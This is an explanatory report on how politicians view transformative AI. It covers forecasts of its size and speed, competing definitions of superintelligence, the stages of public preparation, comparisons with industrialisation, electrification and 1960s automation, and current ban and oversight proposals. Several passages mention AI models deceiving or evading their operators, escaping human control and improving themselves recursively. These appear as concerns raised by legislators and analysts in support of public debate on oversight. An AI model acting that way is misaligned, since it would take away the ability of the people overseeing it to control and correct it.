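# Political leaders' views of transformative AI and the state of public preparation

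## The claim and the terms it depends on

Many politicians now believe that artificial intelligence will change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but in years rather than generations, and that governments are not ready. Pete Buttigieg, US transportation secretary under President Joe Biden and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, gives one of the plainest statements of this view in his short essay *We Are Still Underreacting on AI* (24 June 2025).

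He wrote that AI is about to change what it is like to be human, in ways that rival the Enlightenment or the Industrial Revolution, and that this will take less than four years. He called the country "dangerously underprepared" and blamed American society in general and the political and policy world in particular, including his own Democratic Party. He also worried about physical dangers, but he wanted more attention given to wealth and poverty, work, citizenship and power, isolation and belonging.

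The essay is a call to pay attention, and it has the weaknesses of one. Buttigieg proposes no measure and gives no odds for his forecast. His comparisons are also inconsistent. Soon after the Enlightenment comparison, he calls for at least as much political imagination as the country needed for the Great Depression, the Second World War, electricity and the internet, which were changes of very different sizes.

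A month later Buttigieg was more specific. *Pete Buttigieg warns Democrats can't go back to status quo* (2025), published by the US public radio network NPR on 28 July, covers an interview with him but leaves out his comments on AI. The interviewer, Steve Inskeep, published those comments separately in *Pete Buttigieg has a warning about AI* and remarked that they had drawn less notice than the rest. Buttigieg said that half of entry-level jobs might be gone in three or four years. He compared this with the loss of car-industry jobs in the Midwest of his childhood, and guessed that the new disruption could be ten or even a hundred times worse. He gave no source for either figure in the published conversation.

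In NPR's *An AI expert on the future of our workforce* (2025), broadcast the following week, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson called Buttigieg "spot on" and said that very little attention was going into adapting the economy. He was answering Inskeep's question about whether Buttigieg was right to raise the concern, and he did not vouch for the figure of one half. He also pointed out that new jobs were appearing as well as old ones disappearing. The newspaper columnist Matt K. Lewis quoted the essay and predicted that AI would probably disrupt politics more than covid had.

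### Three claims in one

Buttigieg's sentence about high school holds three separate claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. **Size.** The change will be about as large as the Industrial Revolution.
2. **Speed.** It will take a few years.
3. **Preparation.** What governments and the public have in place falls short of what the change will require.

Any one of these can be true while the others are false, so it is a mistake to accept or reject them as a package, as people tend to do. If AI remakes the economy over sixty years, the change will be large but slow, and parliaments will have many chances to respond. AI might instead take over most call-centre work within three years and leave the rest of the economy much as it was, which would be a fast but small change.

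A government can also be unprepared for a change that is neither large nor fast. The decline of Midwestern car jobs was much less disruptive than the Industrial Revolution, and Buttigieg guessed that it was a tenth or a hundredth as disruptive as what is coming. Yet Brynjolfsson said the country did not manage that earlier trade shock well and left a lot of people behind. A government could also be ready for a large, fast change. For example, if a legislature has already passed a rule that extends payments to the unemployed whenever the jobless rate crosses a set level, the extension takes effect without a new vote, however quickly the layoffs come.

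The third claim depends on the first two in one respect. Calling a country underprepared means comparing what it has in place with what the expected change would require, and the difference is the preparation gap. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as the spreadsheet can look at a short list of AI laws and see no gap. So two politicians can agree on what Congress has passed and still disagree about whether the country is ready.

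Only the claim about preparation can be checked directly today. Buttigieg's four years end in mid-2029, and the forecast about entry-level jobs can be checked between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Until then, judgements of the change's size depend on comparisons with earlier transitions, and judgements of its speed depend on measures of AI progress and how quickly people adopt the technology.

### What AI can do in December 2026

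These systems have changed a good deal since Buttigieg wrote. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, which means that a person sets a goal and the model pursues it by browsing the web, writing and running programs, sending messages, and sometimes dividing the work among many copies of itself. Models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Anyone can download Chinese models that are only months behind. Developers' methods for keeping a model to its instructions, and for noticing when it departs from them, remain imperfect.

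### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy brought the term into use in 2016, with a definition that also included changes on the scale of the agricultural revolution, or larger than either. It later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" sounds so similar. Some writers use "transformative AI" for a smaller change, on the scale of electricity or the combustion engine. Buttigieg did not use the term in his essay, but the change he described is large enough to fit it.

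*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. The entry *Transformative AI* on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated AI risk, notes that both terms describe what a system can do, while transformative AI describes the system's effect on the world.

AI could be transformative without being AGI. A system that did everything human scientists do in developing some other important technology would meet a fuller 2016 definition of transformative AI, which the LessWrong entry reproduces, even if it were poor at much else. AGI might also exist for years without transforming much if it cost too much to run, or if employers and regulators were slow to let it work. Economists often link the two ideas. The *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*,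 a set of conference papers, moves from the largest economic change since the Industrial Revolution straight to AI that equals human thinking in virtually every domain, which may arrive within a decade. This assumes that such AI would cause such a change, which is reasonable but uncertain.

"Superintelligence" now has the least settled meaning of these words, because American politicians use it in at least three ways. Industry figures generally use it for systems far more capable than humans. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that people could hardly stay in control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a much lower threshold. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of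 a bill to outlaw superintelligence, the word covers any system that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could be easily modified to do so. Most people would call such a system AGI. Their definition also covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever else it can do.

President Donald Trump's meaning is the broadest. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that he had signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explained that the order uses federal law's existing definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. A program that suggests films fits that definition. Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any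 other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, called the immediate change linguistic, since statutes keep the old term. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence".

Other politicians refused to follow. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near the real threshold, according to Giella. The choice of definition affects what a ban on superintelligence would cover. A ban using the meaning in Trump's order would cover even spam filters, whereas one using Wang's would cover only systems more capable than today's public models.

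### Who prepares, and what counts as preparation

The term *political elite* means elected politicians, senior officials and the commentators who shape their debate. It includes Buttigieg, even though he currently holds no office, as well as Inskeep and Lewis. It does not include the heads of AI companies, although their forecasts influence the same debate.

*Preparation* means the laws, money, institutions and habits that are in place before a change arrives. Speeches and bills are only steps towards it. It helps to distinguish four stages, because politicians can claim credit at each one even though only the last benefits anyone.

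A speech does not commit the speaker to act, and the same urgent words can serve opposite programmes. On 24 March 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, told a technology forum that "inaction is unacceptable" (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026). He wanted to clear the way for American companies and regulate only where necessary. In September Buttigieg attacked Johnson for saying that Congress should not rush on AI, in a clip that the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) transcribed. Johnson's two positions are compatible, since he can want companies to build quickly and Congress to take its time over rules. It is therefore worth asking what a speaker wants done before counting a speech as a call to prepare.

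A bill is a proposed law that shows what its sponsors would do with a majority, which they usually lack. The proposal from Sanders and Casar is still a bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

A law is binding, though it often only requires someone to set something up. A working programme has the staff, money and procedures it needs and does what it was designed to do. Unemployment insurance, which pays people for a limited time after they lose a job if they meet work-history rules, is a working programme because someone laid off this week can file a claim.

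A measure's *lead time* is the time from deciding on it to having it work. A small American example shows how that time adds up. Section 1535 of the annual defence act requires the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials to forecast AI development, study what adversaries are doing and plan for advanced systems. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that these systems include AGI. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a stand-alone bill, had proposed a similar body in July 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the following dates.

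| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Proposal | 14 March 2025 |
| Enactment | 18 December 2025 |
| Deadline for forming the committee | 1 April 2026 |
| Deadline for its report to Congress | 31 January 2027 |

The time from enactment to report is more than 13 months, and the time from proposal to report is more than 22, nearly half of Buttigieg's four years. The result is a committee and a report, and any measure the committee recommends would then have to go through the same stages. A deadline in a statute also doesn't prove that anyone met it.

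Executive action fits this scheme awkwardly. A president can order agencies to act at once, but the next president can cancel the order. In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Because it has a name and leaders, it can look further along than a bill. It may well coordinate useful work, but it depends on the president's continued interest. The renaming order has a different problem, which is that it is fully in force but does nothing to prepare anyone.

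Members of Congress who follow the subject think that few measures have got past the second stage. In remarks republished by his office, Representative Lieu said he could not name a single law with guardrails on AI that the House Republican leadership had passed this term. Representative Don Beyer, also a Democrat, named one exception, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It was the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images of people, including AI-made fakes, without their consent. That law could be counted either as a guardrail on AI or as a rule about what people may publish. Both men belong to the minority party and have reason to criticize the record, but Inskeep's view was similar. He wrote that many lawmakers called AI the most important issue of their lifetimes when it reached the centre of public debate in 2022, but had since done little.

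### Prepared for what?

The preparation claim needs dividing again, because a country can be prepared in one respect and unprepared in another. The first kind of preparation concerns incomes and jobs, including what happens to people whose work disappears and who pays. In the NPR interview, Buttigieg called safety regulation important but said that a government that did nothing else would miss the displacement of workers, because rules about a technology don't settle how people make a living. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, groups measures for workers under the headings "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, is working on the problem with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana. She said in November 2026 that she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would deal with it,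 according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

Public oversight of AI is a separate task from supporting people who lose their jobs, since even generous unemployment insurance would not help detect a model that evades its operators. Oversight covers the power to inspect advanced systems, stop dangerous ones and respond to failures, including loss of control, which means AI acting outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop. The Sanders–Casar bill is almost entirely about oversight and would not pay anything to laid-off workers.

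Governments have the least control over people's own plans, such as what to study, which trade to enter and how much to save. Even specialists offer little good advice on these choices. Brynjolfsson's first recommendation was retraining, with an emphasis on interpersonal skills and on managing AI agents. Inskeep objected that retraining schemes in the industrial Midwest had sounded good but helped few people much. Asked whether students should turn from science and engineering to the humanities, Brynjolfsson said both would have their place and pointed to the high pay for people who are good at building AI. That may be right, but it gives very little guidance to a seventeen-year-old choosing a degree.

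## Comparisons with the Industrial Revolution and other past transitions

Politicians who compare AI with something from the past are usually also hinting at what to do about AI. If it is like the steam engine, governments should worry about wages, schools and towns that lose their main employer, but if it is like the atomic bomb, they should worry about who has it. People who agree that AI matters enormously can therefore want quite different policies if they choose different comparisons.

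### Who compares AI with what

Like Buttigieg, Representative Ted Lieu has compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. He has said that AI has already reshaped the world as the steam engine did, and that in a few years it will become "a supersonic jet engine" with a personality. Both men expect AI to remake the economy, so work and income are the obvious subjects for policy.

Pope Leo XIV has drawn the same comparison since the first days of his papacy. In his first formal address to the cardinals, two days after his election in May 2025, he said he had taken his name mainly from Leo XIII, who wrote the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* during "the first great industrial revolution" (USCCB, *Pope Leo*, 2025). That encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching from 1891, dealt with the exploitation of workers. He told the cardinals that the Church now faced another industrial revolution. The Week's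 *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026) notes that he signed his own encyclical on AI on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. His encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), has separate sections on the value of work and on unemployment. In remarks published ten days later, he called AI a transformation "of similar magnitude" to the industrial one, with perhaps even greater consequences (Holy See Press Office, 2026).

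Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, prefers to compare AI to nuclear weapons. She said that AI raises "some of the same fundamental questions that nukes did", namely how to use it, who should use it and under what rules. The comparison suggests state control of AI, because governments own all nuclear weapons, but someone could ask Slotkin's questions and still want private companies to build AI.

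Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, contrasted AI with the moon landing. He said the finish line is much less clear this time and might be AGI, but he still assumed there is a race. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, called winning at AI as important as the dollar's position as the world's reserve currency. His comparison suggests a lasting advantage for whichever country leads, rather than the single moment of victory suggested by the moon landing.

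Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, compared AI to the arrival of our own ancestors about 50,000 years ago. He said they were the last higher intelligence to appear on Earth, and that their arrival did not work out well for the Neanderthals. If that comparison is right, people face replacement, and wages are a minor matter. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, likens the development of AI algorithms to the evolution of living things, and he worries because many of the strategies that organisms have evolved are deceptive.

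Nobody can check Sherman's comparison against wage records, but the economic comparisons come with figures. These give a less comforting picture of pay, and a less dramatic one of the speed of change, than the speeches do.

### What happened to pay

The Industrial Revolution eventually made British workers much better off, but only after a long wait. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) measured this wait, which he named after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in the 1840s.

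Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Real wages therefore fell by about 23% relative to output per worker (112/146 = 0.77). Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, so real wages rose by about 17% relative to output per worker (223/190 = 1.17).

Allen's growth rates for shorter periods show when the worst of it came.

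| Period | Growth in output per worker, per year | Growth in real wages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

From 1800 to 1830, as the famous inventions came into use, output per worker grew by about a fifth, but the average worker's wage did not rise for those thirty years, most of a working life. An earlier version of the study, Allen's *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, measured from 1800 to 1840 and found that output per worker rose by 37% while wages stagnated.

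The gains went to business owners. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60% to around half and did not return to its old level until about 1900.

Allen explains the pause with a model of economic growth. New techniques made each worker more productive, but employers needed more capital to take advantage of this, including machines, workshops, and housing for the people moving to the towns. Capital and labour were poor substitutes for each other. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.2 for 1810, which means a 10% change in the cost of labour relative to capital would change the ratio of capital to labour that employers used by only about 2%. Capital was therefore scarce, and its owners could earn high profits.

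Those profits also funded the investment that later allowed wages to rise. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landowners about 14% of their rents. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the century, the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

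This explanation matters more for AI than the 23% figure. British wages recovered because employers still needed workers to use all the new capital. Something similar could happen again if AI mostly makes workers more productive. But if it mostly replaces them, further investment would buy more substitutes for workers, and nothing in Allen's model implies that pay would catch up. In that case, the British experience could be too optimistic a guide.

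#### The dispute over the wage figures

Economic historians disagree about whether workers lost out. Gregory Clark argues that real wages grew faster than the standard series implies and that the economy grew more slowly. He estimates that output per person rose by only 29% between 1760 and 1860, while Nicholas Crafts estimates 73%. If Clark is right about both wages and growth, workers gained more than capitalists.

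Clark's wage figures depend on a new index of consumer prices. Allen accepts only some of its components, and says that an index combining the best parts of the new and older ones is much closer to the older one. More importantly, Clark's own wage series also shows a pause, with a smaller shift away from labour. Clark's case therefore also depends on the lower estimate of economic growth. That estimate rests partly on how much tax people evaded in 1801. If they hid a lot of income, the country was already richer than the records suggest and grew less afterwards. Allen objects that Clark's evidence comes from rents on new leases, which rose ahead of average rents during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars. Three estimates from around that time put national income between £204 million and £243 million, which fits the standard figure of £232 million.

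Allen is a party to this dispute, so his verdict deserves some caution. The title of a later paper, *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution: Productivity Paradox or Pro-Rich Growth?*, gives the two explanations still in dispute. Real wages may have grown slowly because productivity did, or because the rich took the gains.

Another explanation for the stagnation of wages in the early nineteenth century has little to do with machines. Bad harvests and war made food expensive early in the century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Allen replies that his model reproduces the timing of the stagnation without any of these factors. This is decent evidence, because he fitted the model only to income shares in 1770 and 1860 and used it to calculate the years between. Expensive food could still have made things worse. It is fairly certain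 that wages stagnated, but less certain how much technology was to blame.

Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, when British real wages had been rising for about half a century and the worst decades for British workers were long over. That timing is a reason for caution in citing the encyclical as a model of moral leadership. He was not as late as the British figures suggest, though, because he was writing for the whole Church, and much of Catholic Europe industrialised later than Britain.

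### How long factories took to use electricity

Buttigieg expects the AI transition to take less than four years, whereas the transition to electricity took decades. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

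Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, explained the delay in a short 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electrical generator). Economists at the time faced a similar puzzle about computers. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to the paper, opens with the economist Robert Solow's remark that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

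David's answer was about factory layout. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. Buteau notes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that this gained them almost nothing.

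The big improvement came from giving each machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so architects could design lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. But this required new buildings, and people had to learn how to run them. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* adds that productivity can even seem to fall at first, because companies spend on equipment and learning that do not yet raise output.

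David's *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, treats both machines as "general purpose engines" around which a whole economy reorganises. Sceptics replied that the spread of electricity had little in common with that of computers. David later defended the parallel with further evidence.

A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. Larger gains would probably require the firm to rethink which tasks its junior lawyers do, who checks the work and how it bills clients. These changes take time, and some need permission from regulators or insurers.

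Even so, AI could spread much faster than electric motors did. A factory owner had to put up a new building, whereas an office can use AI on the computers it already has. The supplier can also improve the product for every customer at once. Most of the heavy construction is in data centres, and customers do not each need to build one. AI agents may also be able to help with the reorganisation by writing the new software or drafting the new procedures. The history of electricity is therefore a good reason to doubt that four years is enough to remake an economy, but it does not imply that the process will take forty.

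### The automation alarm of the 1960s

On 22 March 1964, a group of 26 people sent President Lyndon Johnson a warning very similar to Buttigieg's, in a memorandum entitled *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). The group included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Michael Harrington, who had written a book on American poverty. In their covering letter, they complained that neither Americans nor their leaders were aware of the "magnitude and acceleration" of the changes around them.

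Two of their three revolutions were in weapons and human rights. The third, which worried them most, was "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. They expected it to give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less human labour. Like politicians today, they compared it with earlier transitions. They said the agricultural revolution had taken centuries, the industrial revolution had taken less than two centuries, and cybernation was moving faster than either.

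#### What the memorandum predicted

The committee supported its fears with figures. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the 1960s. The committee thought over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out the many who had given up looking. Productivity per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960. The economy had added 4.3 million jobs between 1957 and 1962, but the committee credited only about 200,000 of them to private industry's own efforts. It predicted that if computers spread through the service industries, as many experts expected, private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

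The main proposal was to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked. For the transition, the committee wanted 100,000 extra teachers a year, at least $2 billion a year of public works, and up to a million low-cost homes a year. It also wanted the government to use its licensing powers to control the speed of automation. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, dissented from the transition plan because they thought machines would take the new jobs too.

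The White House replied politely within weeks that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission to study technological change. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in the press and the public at the time, with interest groups demanding action but disagreeing about what it should be. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the proposed commission in July (printed in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, 1964), and in August Congress passed the law to create it.

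#### What the commission found

The commission's fourteen members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the sociologist Daniel Bell, Thomas Watson of IBM, and Robert Solow, who made his remark about computers much later. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM sold them. The commission first met in January 1965 and reported in February 1966, eighteen months after Johnson signed the law.

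*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, rejected the idea that the country would soon produce so much that ordinary employment would become obsolete. Annual productivity growth in the private economy had risen from about 2% before 1947 to 3.2% afterward, but the commission saw no sharp break with the past and did not expect one in the next decade.

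It blamed high unemployment on weak demand. Its reasoning was arithmetic. When each worker produces more, and more people want work, the economy has to sell more goods and services just to keep unemployment where it is. In growth rates per year:

output growth needed = productivity growth + labour force growth − decline in hours worked

The commission put annual growth at about 2.8% for productivity and 1.9% for the labour force over the following five years, and the annual fall in working hours at 0.3% to 0.4%. Output therefore had to grow by roughly 4.3% a year to stop unemployment rising. Between 1953 and 1960, when the labour force was growing more slowly, output grew by only 2.4% a year and unemployment rose. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965, although machines had kept improving in both periods.

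The commission was optimistic because the gap it had found was small enough for the government to close by stimulating demand. By the same calculation, if AI raised productivity by 10% a year and the other figures stayed the same, output would have to grow by about 11.5% a year to keep unemployment steady. That is far beyond anything the American economy has sustained in peacetime.

Although the commission rejected the alarm, it recommended a lot of preparation. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, providing useful public jobs for people who could not find work, and it wanted a minimum income for families. It also proposed 14 years of free public education, a national computer system to match people with jobs, and a permanent program to help families who needed to leave declining areas.

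Its members disagreed about the report's tone. Reuther and four others wrote that it lacked urgency and that the obstacles to solving these problems were political rather than economic. Two other members thought it said too little about the good technology had done, and one of them, Philip Sporn, called automation a logical extension of 200 years of progress.

#### What followed

The unemployment that had prompted the report had fallen by the time it came out, from 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The commission credited tax cuts and other fiscal policies that began in early 1964, and expected the Vietnam War to push the rate down further.

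The memorandum's central forecast was wrong. American private employers have added tens of millions of jobs since 1964. The committee had seen high unemployment alongside impressive new machines and concluded that the machines had caused the unemployment. The United States still has not adopted the main remedies, a general guarantee of a minimum family income and a standing offer of a public job, even though the more cautious commission had supported versions of them.

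This case is useful to sceptics. Jassem (2026), in *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new*, argues that game-changing technologies have always vexed politicians and regulators, and the 1960s fit that description well. The forecast was wrong even though distinguished people supported it with real statistics and a historical comparison. Weak demand can also raise unemployment, so it needs to be ruled out before a rise is taken as proof of AI's effects.

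But the commission limited itself to the next ten years, and its success over that period doesn't show what more capable machines would do. A review in The New York Review of Books made this point in December 1966 with a story about horses. The number of horses in the United States rose until 1910, when there were about twenty million, and their working hours were getting shorter. A commission on horse employment in 1907 could have projected those trends and recommended enough spending to keep every horse in work. Then cars, trucks and tractors replaced the horses, and no amount of government spending would have saved their jobs.

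The reviewer did not think that voters would let what happened to horses happen to people. The reviewer's point was that a sufficiently good substitute for labour creates a problem of distribution between workers and owners, which stimulating demand does not solve. Displaced workers could still do well if they owned shares. The reviewer also noted that minimum income payments, which the commission wanted Congress to study, could by themselves offset any loss in labour's share.

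The commission reasoned that any great change in the pace of technology would most likely appear in output per hour. This test also had a weakness, because in 1900 it would have shown little effect from electricity. Productivity figures are therefore good evidence that a transformation has happened, but much weaker evidence that none is coming.

The commission did collect some evidence that the delays were shrinking. One of its studies measured the time from basic discovery to first commercial product for 20 major innovations. The average was 37 years for 1885 to 1919, 24 years for 1920 to 1944, and 14 years for 1945 to 1964. Another study, of 12 innovations, found that half the firms in an industry took between 1 and 15 years to adopt an innovation after the first firm did. The samples were small, as the commission admitted, but they suggest that the slow spread of electricity was already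 a poor guide to the pace of change by the 1960s.

### Where each comparison fits and where it misleads

| Comparison | Where it fits AI | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Output can rise for decades before most people's pay follows | Employers still needed workers, and the change took generations |
| Electrification | Organisations have to change before a technology pays off | Customers can use AI without putting up new buildings |
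| 1960s automation | Weak demand can look like the work of machines | Today's AI can do many more kinds of work than the computers of 1964 |
| Nuclear weapons | A mistake or misuse could harm people far beyond the country responsible | Private companies build AI, and it has countless ordinary uses |
| Moon landing | Rivalry between countries pushes both to go faster | Nobody agrees where the finish line is, and the winner could still lose control |
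| Neanderthals | People may face something more capable than themselves | People choose whether to build AI and how to train it |

Slotkin's nuclear comparison is more useful for raising questions than for answering them. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the materials are rare and hard to make, whereas an AI model is a computer file, and people can already download strong ones. Controls on the most advanced chips and the largest data centres are more like nuclear controls, because inspectors can count physical things, but such controls would do little about a model that people have already copied.

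The moon landing is the comparison most likely to produce bad policy if taken literally. The Soviet Union suffered no physical harm when Americans reached the moon first, but a country that comes first in AI could still be harmed by an accident with its own system or by one elsewhere. The finish line is also unclear, as Ricketts remarked, so a government can't easily tell when it has won and can slow down.

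Sherman's comparison is historically the weakest, because the Neanderthals did not design modern humans and could not test them or switch them off. But it includes a danger that the industrial comparisons leave out. A steam engine could explode, but it could not pursue a goal or deceive its operator. Lieu, who compares AI with the steam engine, has also said that AI could destroy the world, and nothing in the history of steam would help a government prepare for that. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a reasonable guide to preparing for lost income, if people remember how long British workers waited, but it offers almost no help with overseeing AI systems that can act on their own.

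## What political leaders now say should be done

In late 2026 political leaders argue mostly about the danger that people could lose control of AI, which the industrial comparisons leave out. Nearly all say humans must stay in charge. Some want to stop the most advanced work, while others want to supervise it, build faster than foreign rivals, or deal first with the harms AI already causes. Each group would also judge a country's preparedness by a different test.

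### Stop or pause

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He wants Congress to ban superintelligence and to pause other advanced AI until new safeguards are in place (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) puts the speech on Tuesday the 1st, but Wednesday the 2nd is almost certainly right, because *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) announced it on Wednesday morning as still to come. The speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026).

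Sanders expects AI to bring a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution. On 25 February he told the Senate that the world was beginning "the most profound technological revolution in world history", according to the Congressional Record (2026). Much of his campaign has been about work and wealth. His office warned in an October 2025 report that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. In the summer of 2026 he proposed a yearly payment of $1,000 to Americans, funded by a public shareholding in AI companies.

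In an August letter, he also asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, arguing that AI had reached a "critical threshold" and that their own past commitments obliged them to do so, Common Dreams reported. He said the Senate would act if they did not. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill the following month.

A few weeks before the December speech, several large outages disrupted banks, air travel and email. Sanders said these might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns, although the Trump administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. He was more afraid that AI could escape human control. He admitted that he was no expert and that the experts he trusts might be wrong, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

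Sanders also argued that the authorities would investigate a company whose toys injured children and shut a restaurant whose food made people sick. In both examples someone has already been hurt, whereas he wants Congress to act before that happens. Medicines are a closer parallel, because a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. A similar rule for AI would need an agreed safety test and someone to decide when a model had passed it.

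The main weakness of Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence is its breadth. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The objection in the title is serious because the bill defines superintelligence so broadly that today's strongest models might already qualify. Sanders may not mind, since he wants a pause. But many legislators who would vote to ban future systems would oppose a ban that covers products their constituents use at work.

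Casar seems to have seen the problem. In November he named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI with little or no human involvement. Some people in the industry also worry about this. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". The narrower ban would still be hard to draft, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. Legislators would have to decide how much a human must do before the work counts as human-led.

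The bill has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers after winning the midterms. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

#### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a similar proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in the British Parliament in September 2026, shortly before Sanders and Casar introduced theirs. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, drafted the bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligence and to seek a worldwide ban.

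Sobel's definition is quite different from the American one. It covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. A system could do most office work very well and remain legal. Sobel's definition is closer to what people fear but harder to measure. An examiner can compare a model with people on ordinary tasks, but nobody can safely run a full test of whether it could defeat a government.

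It is a private member's bill, proposed by an MP rather than the government, and such bills rarely become law. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that Britain could not be truly sovereign if it allowed such a system inside its data centres.

People who hold this view think a prepared country would have a ban in force, inspectors able to detect forbidden work, and agreements that bind other countries. No country is close to this. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), no country even has a law specifically about superintelligence.

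### Adopt AI under public control

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to use AI widely, with elected governments setting the limits. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was at a "tipping point". He meant that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling.

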